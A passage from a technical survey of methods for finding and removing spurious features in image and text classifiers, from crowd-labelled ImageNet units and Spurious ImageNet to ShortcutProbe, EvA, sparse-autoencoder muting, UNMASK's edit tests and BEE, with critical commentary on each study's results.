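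A person then has to decide what each unit responds to. Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. They trained it adversarially, on images with small changes designed to cause errors, because this tends to make units easier to interpret. For each pair of class and unit, crowd workers saw the five images that activated the unit most, heatmaps of the pixels responsible, and copies of the images altered to raise the activation further. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, but the altered copy exaggerated only the wires.

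Five workers judged each pair of a hidden unit and a class. If most of them thought the unit responded to the background or a separate object, rather than the main object, the unit counted as spurious for that class. The study covered 232 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, and these pairs came from 93 classes.

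Singla and Feizi also added noise to the regions the heatmaps marked. For the class "drake", noise over any of the spurious regions lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise over any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5%. They note that the method may miss cues without a location in the image, such as a person's gender.

### Why the judgement depends on the class

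*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes. People judged 630 of the resulting 5,000 pairs of class and unit to be spurious, across 357 classes. Each label applies to a pair because the same unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. One unit that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". A car body is core for classes of car but spurious for "car wheel". The paper reports that 63.8% of the spurious features it found were core for some other class.

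To sort the images of a class *c*, they compute

spuriosity(*x*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ (φᵢ(*x*) − μᵢ)/σᵢ

where *S* is the set of units judged spurious for *c*, the sum runs over that set, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of unit *i* over the class. If water is the spurious cue for "otter", an otter in a river scores high and an otter on land scores low. The spurious gap is the accuracy on the ten highest-scoring validation images of each class minus the accuracy on the ten lowest.

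All 89 models that Wang and colleagues compared did worse without the cues, with accuracy 10% to 30% lower. The accuracy gaps tended to be large in the same classes across models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between two models. Wang and colleagues conclude that these biases depend far more on the training data than on the training method. CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, did better on low-spuriosity images than expected from the general trend. This fits the conclusion, since they were trained on different data.

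A gap doesn't prove that the missing cue caused the errors, though. An otter on land might also be smaller in the picture or partly hidden. All the models classified the same 20 images per class, so anything like this that made an image harder to classify would affect many models at once and raise the correlation between them.

In 15.7% of the classes, the gap was negative, meaning the models did worse when the cue was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2% lower on the images with the most visible car bodies. This can happen when a cue raises the score of the correct class but raises the score of another class more. Suppose a close-up of a wheel scores 8 for "car wheel" and 6 for "sports car", and a visible car body adds 2 to the first score and 5 to the second. The scores are then 10 and 11, so the prediction changes to "sports car".

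Many of these errors are debatable, because ImageNet gives each image only one label. A later relabelling found several objects in 14% of the validation images. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, it found several objects in 80% of high-spuriosity images and 8% of low-spuriosity ones. A model that answers "sports car" for a photograph of a whole car isn't really wrong, so a negative gap is a reason to check the labels too.

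The same units can be used for new tasks. Wang and colleagues kept the adversarially trained network fixed and fitted only a new final layer, which takes minutes. On Waterbirds, they found units that respond to the background. On CelebA, the task was to tell blond from brown hair, and the known spurious feature was gender. There they found units that respond to faces and appear to track skin colour.

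### Photographs of the cue without the object

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, use a stricter test, calling a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger the class when the object is absent. For example, networks classified bird feeders with no bird as "hummingbird". ImageNet's test images can't show this error, because hummingbird feeders appear only in pictures of hummingbirds. In other cases two classes share a cue. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains but more often with fireboats, so the networks labelled many fountains "fireboat".

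Their candidates are combinations of units. For class *k*, let ψₖ(*x*) be the vector of all the contributions *w*ₖⱼφⱼ(*x*), and let ψ̄ₖ be its mean over the class's training images. Principal component analysis finds the directions *v*ₗ along which the contributions vary most within the class. The part of the class score that comes from component *l* is

αₗ(*x*) = ⟨**1**, *v*ₗ⟩ ⟨ψₖ(*x*) − ψ̄ₖ, *v*ₗ⟩

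where **1** is a vector of ones and the brackets are inner products. Adding up the αₗ gives the class score, apart from a constant.

This approach can find cues that appear in only some of a class's images. For example, a feeder is fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, so it changes the mean contribution only a little but makes the contributions vary. The feeder showed up in the second component but in none of the five units with the highest mean contributions.

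For each component, the method then alters a plain grey image to increase αₗ. For each class, it keeps the ten components whose altered images the network most confidently assigns to that class. If an altered image looks like a feeder with no bird, the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger the class. One person reviewed all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

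For each of 100 of these features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 real photographs that show the cue without the object, and they named the dataset Spurious ImageNet. A model's score is the chance that it gives a class a higher predicted probability on a genuine image of that class than on a cue-only photograph, averaged over the 100 classes. A perfect model scores 1.

| Model | Training data | Score | Score with SpuFix |
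|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger dataset that includes some of the cues, such as bird feeders and flags, as classes. Training on it penalizes a network for confusing the feeder with the bird, which probably explains part of the improvement. SpuFix subtracts the positive contributions of the flagged components from the class score without retraining. It lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table, and by at most 0.1 for the other models.

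The scores don't measure how often such cues mislead a model in practice. A photograph entered the dataset only if at least two of four networks had misclassified it. One of the four was the adversarially trained ResNet-50, so its low score partly reflects this selection.

### Directions that confused classes share

These early methods relied on people to inspect each candidate. By 2025, several methods instead used the pattern of activations or errors across classes to choose what to suppress. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) starts from images of different classes that receive the same prediction. If a network predicts "waterbird" for both a duck and a sparrow, each in front of a lake, the two images may share a cue unrelated to the bird.

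ShortcutProbe looks for *K* directions in the last hidden layer that are enough to reproduce such predictions. The directions are the columns of a matrix *A*, and the matrix

*P* = *A*(*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ

projects an image's activation vector *v* onto them, so *Pv* is the closest vector to *v* that the *K* directions can form. The method chooses *A* to minimise

*L*_det + η · mean‖*Pv* − *v*‖²

Here *L*_det is the final layer's error in reproducing the network's original prediction, right or wrong, from *Pv* instead of *v*. The other term, weighted by η, keeps the projection close to the image's real activations.

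The method then retrains the final layer to minimise λ*L*_ori/*L*_spu. *L*_ori is the error on the full activations and *L*_spu is the error on the projections, both measured against the true labels. The ratio is small when the layer classifies images well but can't do so from the suspect directions alone. (As published, λ multiplies the whole ratio, so it can't change where the minimum lies, only the size of the training steps.)

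Finding the directions requires images that the network misclassifies. It misclassifies few training images, so Zheng and colleagues use half of the validation set. The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the groups combine the diagnosis with race and gender. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the final layer on held-out data. It normally balances that data across the groups, but here it had only the class labels.

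| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3 | 45.6 | 22.0 |
| DFR with class labels | 90.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8 | 83.4 | 75.0 |

The approach also worked on text. On MultiNLI, where the spurious feature is negation, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.0% to 74.3%.

On Waterbirds and CheXpert, DFR achieved nearly the same improvement as ShortcutProbe, so most of the improvement seems to come from retraining on held-out data. The 11-point difference between the two methods on CelebA is better evidence that penalising the detected directions helps. However, penalising random directions also helped in a test on CheXpert.

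The definition also doesn't guarantee that the directions are spurious. If *K* equalled the number of units, the projection would leave every vector unchanged and reproduce every prediction, including those based on core features. Even with a small *K*, a core feature such as a duck-like bill could cause a landbird to be misclassified. The directions are therefore only candidates, and someone should inspect them.

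### Erasing connections class by class

*Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations* (He, Xu and Yao, 2025) introduces EvA, a method with two versions. EvA scores every connection between a unit and a class, sets the weights of the most suspect connections to zero, and retrains the rest of the final layer.

EvA-C requires a second dataset in which the spurious correlation is weaker or absent. It measures how consistent a unit's activations are within a class:

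*C*(*i*, *k*) = −*d*(φᵢ in class *k*, training data; φᵢ in class *k*, second dataset)

Here *d* is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. A low *C* means the unit behaves differently in the two datasets. Like BiasSeeker's comparison of network recordings, this comparison measures variation across contexts within each class.

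EvA-E needs only the training data to score the connections. It uses what He and colleagues call evidence energy, the mean over the training images of class *k* of

−*p*ₖ(*x*) *w*ₖᵢ φᵢ(*x*)

where *p*ₖ(*x*) is the predicted probability of the class. The most negative values mark the connections that add most to the network's confidence, and EvA-E erases those.

On training images, *p*ₖ is usually close to 1, so evidence energy is nearly the negative of the contribution that Singla and Feizi used. EvA-E therefore erases the connections that they would have shown to crowd workers, without checking whether any are core. He and colleagues justify this by simplicity bias, assuming that spurious features are simpler and less noisy than core ones. But if the core feature is easier to learn, the same rule will erase it. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell sharply once EvA-E had erased more than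 about 50% of the connections, or EvA-C more than about 60%.

With two classes, erasing one connection may also leave the shortcut available. Suppose a unit that responds to water has a weight of 1 to "waterbird" and −1 to "landbird". The prediction depends on the difference between these weights, which is 2. If EvA-E erases only the first connection, retraining can restore the difference by changing the other weight to −2. The results still suggest that erasing helps.

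The next table gives results for a ResNet-18, in percent. BAR is a set of photographs of six activities whose usual backgrounds change in the test data.

| Method | Trains on extra data | Waterbirds, worst group | BAR, overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 63.7 | 60.5 |
| EvA-E | no | 81.3 | 73.7 |
| DFR | yes | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| EvA-C | yes | 86.7 | 89.4 |

BAR has no validation set, so DFR and EvA-C used extra data from its test set, which makes their BAR results look better than they would be in practice. EvA-E also needs validation data to choose how many connections to erase, but this data doesn't have to be balanced. With a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, EvA-E's worst-group accuracy was 86.6% with unbiased validation data and 85.8% with biased validation data.

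He and colleagues also compared erasing connections separately for each class with erasing the same units for every class. On BAR, erasing them separately gave higher accuracy, and any two classes shared few erased units. This agrees with the ImageNet finding that a unit can be spurious for one class and useful for another.

### How cleanly units separate core and spurious signals

Erasing a unit or a connection works best if it carries only a spurious signal. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, measured how often this is the case. Their neuron spurious score for unit *i* is

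*s*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σⱼ (Σ *b*ᵢⱼ ⊙ *m*ⱼ)/(Σ *b*ᵢⱼ)

where *b*ᵢⱼ marks the pixels of image *j* that matter most to the unit, *m*ⱼ marks the pixels that show the spurious feature, ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and the inner sums run over the pixels. The score is thus the average share of the unit's focus that falls on the spurious feature.

They compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which split an image into patches and exchange information between all of them. One of their datasets was ISIC, a collection of skin photographs. In its training set, nearly half of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do.

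In a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC, the units' scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some units consistently responded to the coloured patch and others to the lesion, while those in between responded to the patch in some images and the lesion in others. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Le and colleagues found no clear set of units that responded to the coloured patch, and some attention heads combined information from the patch and the lesion. The next table shows the effect of retraining the final layer with DFR, this time with balanced groups.

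| Network and dataset | Average score | After DFR | Worst-group accuracy (%) | After DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ISIC | 0.40 | 0.39 | 37 | 71 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 0.45 | 0.42 | 46 | 82 |
| ViT-B/16, ISIC | 0.23 | 0.26 | 16 | 76 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 0.14 | 0.14 | 66 | 86 |

Accuracy rose a lot while the average scores hardly changed, so DFR seems to combine the units differently rather than remove the spurious ones. Removing only the units with scores above 0.7 from the ResNet-18 on ISIC raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to just 40%.

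Signals also overlap in earlier layers. Le and colleagues pruned connections throughout the ResNet-18, using training data that excluded benign images with a coloured patch. The pruned network treated images with and without the patch almost alike. But its accuracy on malignant images without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, so some of the removed connections had also helped to recognise cancer.

The comparison between architectures depends on heatmaps, and the transformer's are more spread out. This lowers its score on ISIC, where the coloured patch is small. On Waterbirds, the spurious feature is the whole background, so spread-out heatmaps should score high, but the transformer's average is only 0.14. Units with empty heatmaps count as zero, which may partly explain the low average. The evidence that transformers mix the two signals more is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

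### Removing pieces of the image

Another approach for vision transformers removes one piece of the image at a time instead of interpreting units. The transformer in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) represents an image as 196 tokens, one for each patch of 16 × 16 pixels, and can process the image with a token missing. Removing a token avoids the need to paint over part of the picture, which can itself change the prediction. A token's influence is the fall in the predicted probability of the correct class when it is removed.

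They then compare the influence of tokens outside the object's bounding box with that of tokens inside it. The average index (A-TSI) divides the mean influence outside by the mean influence inside, and the maximum index (M-TSI) does the same with the largest influences. A value above 1 suggests a shortcut. Suppose the means are 0.001 outside and 0.004 inside, but one token outside, on a watermark, has an influence of 0.12, while the largest inside is 0.05. The average index is 0.25, which looks safe, but the maximum index is 2.4.

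On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that models with the same architecture relied on spurious cues to very different degrees depending on how they were trained. This qualifies the conclusion of *Spuriosity Rankings* that the training method matters much less than the data. Both studies found that some classes cause problems for many models. Common sources of the spurious cues included watermarks and background artifacts.

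The method works better for concentrated cues than for spread-out ones. If water fills half the picture, removing one patch leaves plenty of water, so each token may have almost no influence even if the model depends on the water. The bounding box also only approximates the core feature. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can mislead when an image contains secondary objects or has an inconsistent label.

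### Muting units of a sparse autoencoder

If single units mix core and spurious signals, one can try to separate the signals before removing anything. A sparse autoencoder, a tool also used to interpret language models, is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations in terms of many more units, few of which are active at once. In April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to the last hidden layer of image classifiers. They train it to minimise

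mean‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · mean Σ|*h*|

where *x* is the original activation vector, *x̂* is its reconstruction, *h* contains the activations of the new units, and λ is 0.7. The second term keeps most of the new units inactive.

People then mark which of a few images contain the spurious feature. The method correlates each new unit's activation with these marks, sets the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, and reconstructs the layer. The original classifier stays unchanged.

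In the smallest test, all 50 marked images belonged to one class, such as waterbirds, with 25 on water and 25 on land. Keeping the class fixed requires less marking. It also means that if a unit tracks the background in these images, the label can't explain the correlation, because the label never varies. The table compares worst-group accuracy, in percent, with that of DFR, which needed marked images from all four groups.

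| Network and dataset | No correction | Sparse autoencoder, 50 images | DFR, 100 images | DFR, 800 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5 | 74.3 | 20.6 | 73.0 |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 81.8 | 78.4 | 83.4 |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 66.1 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 45.6 | 58.4 | 57.0 |

With few marked images, muting did better than DFR in three of the four cases. DFR did better in the fourth, which was AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on Waterbirds. DFR with 800 images also beat muting with 50 in two of the other three cases. Muting can't discover shortcuts by itself, because someone has to know which cue to mark. It would therefore be used after one of the earlier methods, which can suggest the cue.

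Ahsan and colleagues report that accuracy stayed about the same until they had muted over 70% of the new units, and they take this as a sign that the autoencoder reliably separates core from spurious features. But if muting 1% of the units is enough to remove the shortcut, muting most of the others should eventually remove core features too. Accuracy may instead have stayed stable because many of the units are redundant or almost never active. Checking how many units respond to any image would help distinguish these explanations.

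## Testing whether the trained model uses a flagged feature

A model may ignore a feature that ranks high in the data, so an analyst needs to check whether the model uses it. One way is to mute a hidden unit inside the model. When the flagged feature is a word, a phrase or an object in a picture, the analyst can instead change the input and see whether the prediction changes.

### Predictivity and availability

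*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, separates two properties that influence whether a network uses a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, which class counts roughly measure. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. For example, a large patch of colour is more available than a small shape, even if both predict the label equally well.

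Their experiment varied the two independently. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, a core value *z*_c and a shortcut value *z*_s. Both values tend to be positive for one label and negative for the other, so the sign of each is a guess at the label, and predictivity is the share of guesses that are right. The network sees only a vector of 100 numbers,

*x* = α_s*w*_s*z*_s + α_c*w*_c*z*_c

where *w*_s and *w*_c are random directions of length 1. Raising the ratio α_s/α_c makes the shortcut take up more of the input without changing how well it predicts.

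The core value was right 90% of the time throughout. After training, Hermann and colleagues tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two values and compared its decisions with the sign of each value. Because the two values are correlated, even the best possible classifier may use the shortcut a little. For example, if the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the best classifier weights the core value about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut. They therefore subtracted the best classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's.

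When both values were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the more available one. With a large enough ratio, they favoured the shortcut even though it was less predictive. At a ratio of 64, with a shortcut that was right 85% of the time, deeper networks were more biased towards it, while linear networks showed little bias. A ResNet-18 showed the same bias on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two values. It favoured the circle when the circle was much larger than the square, even if the circle's colour was less predictive.

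A ranking by class counts would put the core value first in every dataset where it was more predictive, whatever the ratio, so we can't use the ranking to predict which feature the network will use. A network may also ignore a predictive cue that is hard to extract or too rare to affect training much.

### Changing only the flagged feature

The direct test is to change the flagged feature, hold everything else fixed, and measure how often the prediction changes. This test also needs a control, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model trained on source A of the earlier NLI example receives 200 contradictions whose hypotheses contain "not". An editor removes "not" from each hypothesis without changing the label, for example by rewriting "The man is not indoors" as "The man is outdoors". The prediction changes in 38 cases, or 19%.

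But almost any rewording changes some predictions. A control edit should alter about as many words and leave "not" in place, as in "The guy is not indoors". If the control changes 14 predictions, or 7%, only the remaining 12 points are evidence about "not". Treating the two sets of edits as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.19 × 0.81/200 + 0.07 × 0.93/200) = 0.033

so 12 points is 3.6 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. The average change in the label's predicted probability is a more sensitive measure, since a model can lose confidence without changing its answer.

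Deleting "not" can spoil the test because it often reverses the meaning of the hypothesis, and a model that interprets it correctly should then change its prediction. Replacing "never" with "rarely" may also change the correct label, from contradiction to neutral. If a clumsy edit leaves the sentence ungrammatical, the prediction may change because the text is odd. A control edit corrects for this only if it is about equally clumsy.

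Removing one cue without removing another is harder. A hypothesis without "not" may also be shorter or share more words with its premise, and both length and word overlap predict labels in MNLI.

An unchanged prediction is also ambiguous. If a hypothesis contains both "not" and "nobody", removing one may have no effect because the other is enough to produce the same prediction. Adding the feature to examples with other labels can reveal this kind of reliance.

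Language models now write many of these edits, and they tend to fix typos and tidy formatting even when not asked to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a control for this in studies of reward models, which score a language model's responses, often to train it. A language model rewrites each response to change one attribute, such as sentiment, and then rewrites the result to change the attribute back. *RATE* compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the original.

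Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.5 for negative sentiment and adds 0.3 for correct spelling. A positive response with typos scores 2.0, and its negative rewrite, which has no typos, scores 1.8. Comparing these two gives a sentiment effect of 0.2. The second rewrite is positive again and still has no typos, so it scores 2.3. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0.5.

Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average if the incidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they affect the reward independently of the attribute. Negation could violate the first condition. If the rewriter lengthens sentences when it removes "not" and shortens them when it puts "not" back, the effect of length doesn't cancel out.

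### UNMASK, step by step

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole sequence for text classifiers, from proposing features to testing and retraining the model. On MNLI, the pipeline has four steps before retraining.

1. Propose rules. GPT-4o, a language model, reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. Each pattern is a line of Python code that is true or false for any pair, such as a test of whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o repairs it. Discarding duplicates and faulty rules cut 625 candidates to 172.

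2. Filter them. Fisher's exact test, with false discovery control, looks for an association between each rule and each label in 70% of the pairs. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of the label when the rule holds by the odds when it doesn't, must be at least 1.5. (For "not" and contradiction in source A, it is about 10.) Each association must pass again on the other 30%. The filter excludes rules that hold for over 90% of a label's examples, because these may be part of the label's definition. It then merges rules that tend to hold together and keeps the ten that score highest on odds ratio, coverage and precision.

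3. Screen the model. Among the pairs where the rule holds but the associated label is wrong, the model should predict that label more often than it does when the rule doesn't hold. All ten rules passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, a related language model.

4. Edit the inputs. GPT-4o rewrites pairs so that the rule no longer holds but the label stays the same. Running the rule confirms the first condition, and Qwen3-32B checks the second by labelling the new pair without knowing the intended answer. The model counts as using the feature if the label's average probability falls by more than 3 points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

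The replication in step 2 guards against chance, but both parts of the data come from MNLI. The claim that a pattern is irrelevant to the task therefore depends mostly on GPT-4o's judgement in step 1.

In the results table, "Pairs" is the number of distinct examples with an accepted edit, and the drop is in percentage points. The drops appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were under 3 points for the three features that only BERT used.

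| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Drop | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | yes | yes |
| Over 50% word overlap | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | yes | yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | yes | yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | yes | yes |
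| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times premise length | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | yes | yes |
| "Is", "there" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | yes | no |
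| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | no | no |

BERT therefore used nine of the ten features and RoBERTa used six. Each model used the same features across three training runs. Features with higher odds ratios don't always affect the model more. Removing the word-overlap rules caused the largest drops, even though these rules have some of the lowest ratios.

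Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the last row as a case where a strong association in the data didn't lead the model to use the feature. But that row had only 27 pairs, and its drop of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9 for negation in general. Dividing the t-statistic by the square root of the number of pairs gives a standardised effect of 0.32 for the rejected feature and 0.28 for negation on BERT. The rejected feature may have had too few pairs for the test to detect its effect. The paper estimates that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

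Some of the ten rules also describe the same shortcut. Three measure word overlap, and any hypothesis that contains "no" or "none" also satisfies the general negation rule. GPT-4o removes all the patterns it can from a pair at once, so the drop for a narrow rule may be due to negation. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each drop is an upper bound on the feature's own contribution.

They don't report a control edit, which matters because some edits changed the label. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 accepted NLI edits kept it. If the other 10% changed the label and the model responded correctly, that alone could lower the average probability by up to 10 points, more than half of the drops in the table. The actual effect is probably smaller, since the five failures were borderline cases such as "never" becoming "rarely". For the "is" and "no" rule, the same edits hardly changed RoBERTa's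 output, so label changes are unlikely to explain BERT's drop there.

### Why BERT and RoBERTa differ

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the difference between the models to RoBERTa's stronger pretraining, but they don't test this. Pretraining is the general training on text that comes before a model learns a specific task, and RoBERTa's used more data and more varied data than BERT's. The models also trained on MNLI with different batch sizes, 450 examples for RoBERTa and 1,024 for BERT, so RoBERTa received more than twice as many updates per pass over the data. A test of the pretraining explanation would need to use the same batch size for both models.

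Any advantage also depends on the task. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, RoBERTa had a worst-group accuracy of 55.7% after ordinary training, compared with 59.0% for BERT. Each group combines a label with one of eight identities that comments mention, such as Muslim or black.

### Core features in the edit test

The result was different for SST-2 and IMDB, two sets of film reviews. The filter selected sentiment words such as "terrible" and "excellent", but removing them while preserving the sentiment hardly affected BERT, lowering the probability by an average of 0.3 points in SST-2 and 0.7 in IMDB. Thirteen features had enough examples to test, and none passed. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the models don't exploit these words and that the test guards against flagging core features.

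A simpler explanation is that the review still expresses its sentiment in other ways without "terrible", and a model that can recognize sentiment will detect them. The model could still rely heavily on "terrible" when the word is present.

The test also doesn't always exclude core features. On CivilComments, removing derogatory terms such as "idiot" caused the largest drop, about 67 points for BERT. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so this feature is at least partly core.

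### Retraining with the confirmed rules

UNMASK reuses its confirmed rules to define groups for retraining, so nobody has to label the groups by hand. For each rule, it sorts the training examples by label and by whether the rule holds, then takes equal numbers from each group.

The largest gain on HANS, the test set where word overlap does not predict entailment, came from a version of product of experts that gives more weight to rare groups. Product of experts trains the main model together with a simple model that receives only the flagged features, so the main model benefits less from learning them. BERT's accuracy rose 12.58 points, from 52.4%, barely better than guessing, to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs. RoBERTa began at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

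Much of the gain doesn't require UNMASK's rules. With an unweighted product of experts, the ten words with the highest PMI raised BERT's HANS score to 60.5% in a single run. UNMASK's rules raised it to an average of 63.8% over three runs, but the runs varied enough that the difference could be chance.

DFR worked better on CivilComments, where it reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8% for BERT and 72.1% for RoBERTa with UNMASK's groups. Ravuru and Srivastava aim to match 70.1%, an earlier published result for DFR with hand-labelled groups. Their BERT result varied by about 2 points between runs, so the automatic groups did about as well as the hand-labelled ones.

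The choice of rules affected the results. DFR with the top PMI words reached 64.8%, and passing those words through UNMASK's statistical filter raised this to 68.2%. With a product of experts instead of DFR, however, the PMI words did better than UNMASK's rules (69.3% against 66.0%). There is little evidence that the edit test improved the groups. Excluding the one feature that failed a stricter version of the test raised BERT's DFR result from 70.7% to 71.8%, which is well within the variation between runs.

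### Preference data without a model

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models in which each prompt comes with a preferred response and rejected ones. They split it into its six subsets. In the safety subset, a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for the preferred response. In the mathematics subset, "let me help you solve this step by step" had a ratio of 22.7. In the Focus subset, responses of more than 300 words were more often rejected, with a ratio of 6.4. None of the 95 candidates in the subset on following precise instructions passed the filter.

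They describe these patterns as known biases of reward models, but they didn't test a reward model, so the patterns are only associations in the benchmark. Some may be legitimate. Refusing to give out personal information is often the correct response, so a reward model that scores the refusal higher isn't necessarily using a shortcut. The opening phrase in mathematics is a better candidate for a shortcut, since it has no bearing on whether the solution is right. An analyst could add the phrase to wrong solutions and see whether a reward model's scores rise.

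### Comparing embeddings before and after fine-tuning

Editing is slow, and every candidate feature needs its own set of edits. Evidence from inside the model can first narrow the list of candidates. Fine-tuning, the training that adapts a pretrained model to a task, can change a word's embedding, the vector that represents the word in the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines these changes by feeding each word to the model on its own, before and after fine-tuning, and finding its neighbours, the words with the most similar vectors. If a neutral word's neighbours change to strongly positive or negative words, the model may have started to treat the neutral word as a sign of the label.

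The spurious score measures this change:

(1/*K*) Σ |*g*(*n*ᵢ) − *g*(*n*ᵢ′)|

Here *n*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ′ are the word's *i*-th nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, *K* is 100, and *g* is the positive-class probability that a reference model assigns to each neighbour.

Researchers first planted a shortcut by filtering Amazon reviews so that every training review with "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. The neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music" before fine-tuning, and "disappointing" and "flawed" afterwards. The score for "movie" was 67.4, compared with 0.09 for a model trained on unfiltered reviews. "Film", which had no planted association, scored 0.03 in both models. Accuracy was 95.7% on reviews with the planted pattern but 53.3% on ordinary reviews containing one of the words, so the model was using the shortcut.

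However, a low score doesn't rule this out. When Chew and colleagues froze the pretrained model and trained only the final classifier, the embeddings couldn't change, so the score had to be zero. Accuracy still fell from 89.5% to 77.3%, because the classifier had learned the shortcut from the fixed embeddings.

Without a planted shortcut, there is no clean reference model, so they use the fine-tuned model to judge the neighbours. Depending on the dataset, human annotators agreed that 50% to 60% of the top ten words and 40% to 53% of the top 50 were spurious. In a set of toxic comments, one convincing find was "Canada", whose neighbours changed from other countries to insults.

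The method needs only one dataset, whereas the cross-dataset comparison of word importance needs two. But it assumes the pretrained model is free of the shortcut. If a word was already close to insults before fine-tuning, its neighbours might not change, so the score could miss it.

### Reading a classifier's weights with BEE

BEE (*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*; Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024, published at a conference in 2026) works on a classifier's weights. It uses a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. BEE keeps this model fixed and trains one layer on top, with a weight vector for each class. Each vector starts as the embedding of the class's name, such as "fire truck", and shifts during training towards whatever helps to predict the class.

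To find out where it ended up, BEE collects candidate concepts from automatic captions of the training images and removes those related to any class. The score of a concept with embedding *c* for class *k* is

*w*ₖ · *c* − minⱼ(*w*ⱼ · *c*)

where *w*ₖ is the trained weight vector and the minimum is over all classes. If "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to "fire truck" and its lowest similarity to any class is 0.05, its score is 0.25.

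The formula uses the final weights but not the initial ones. If the similarity between "firemen" and "fire truck" was already 0.28 before training, the drift added only 0.02, but the score is still 0.25. So BEE can identify a concept the classifier is biased towards, but this doesn't show that the new dataset caused the bias. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effect of the dataset from that of the initial weights is an open problem.

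BEE doesn't need examples that break the shortcut. One experiment removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training data, then penalised differences between the classes' similarities to the flagged concepts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%. Using random concepts instead gave only 46.6%, which suggests that the score picked out relevant concepts. BEE can still miss anything that the captions omit or that CLIP's embeddings don't preserve, such as pixel-level detail.

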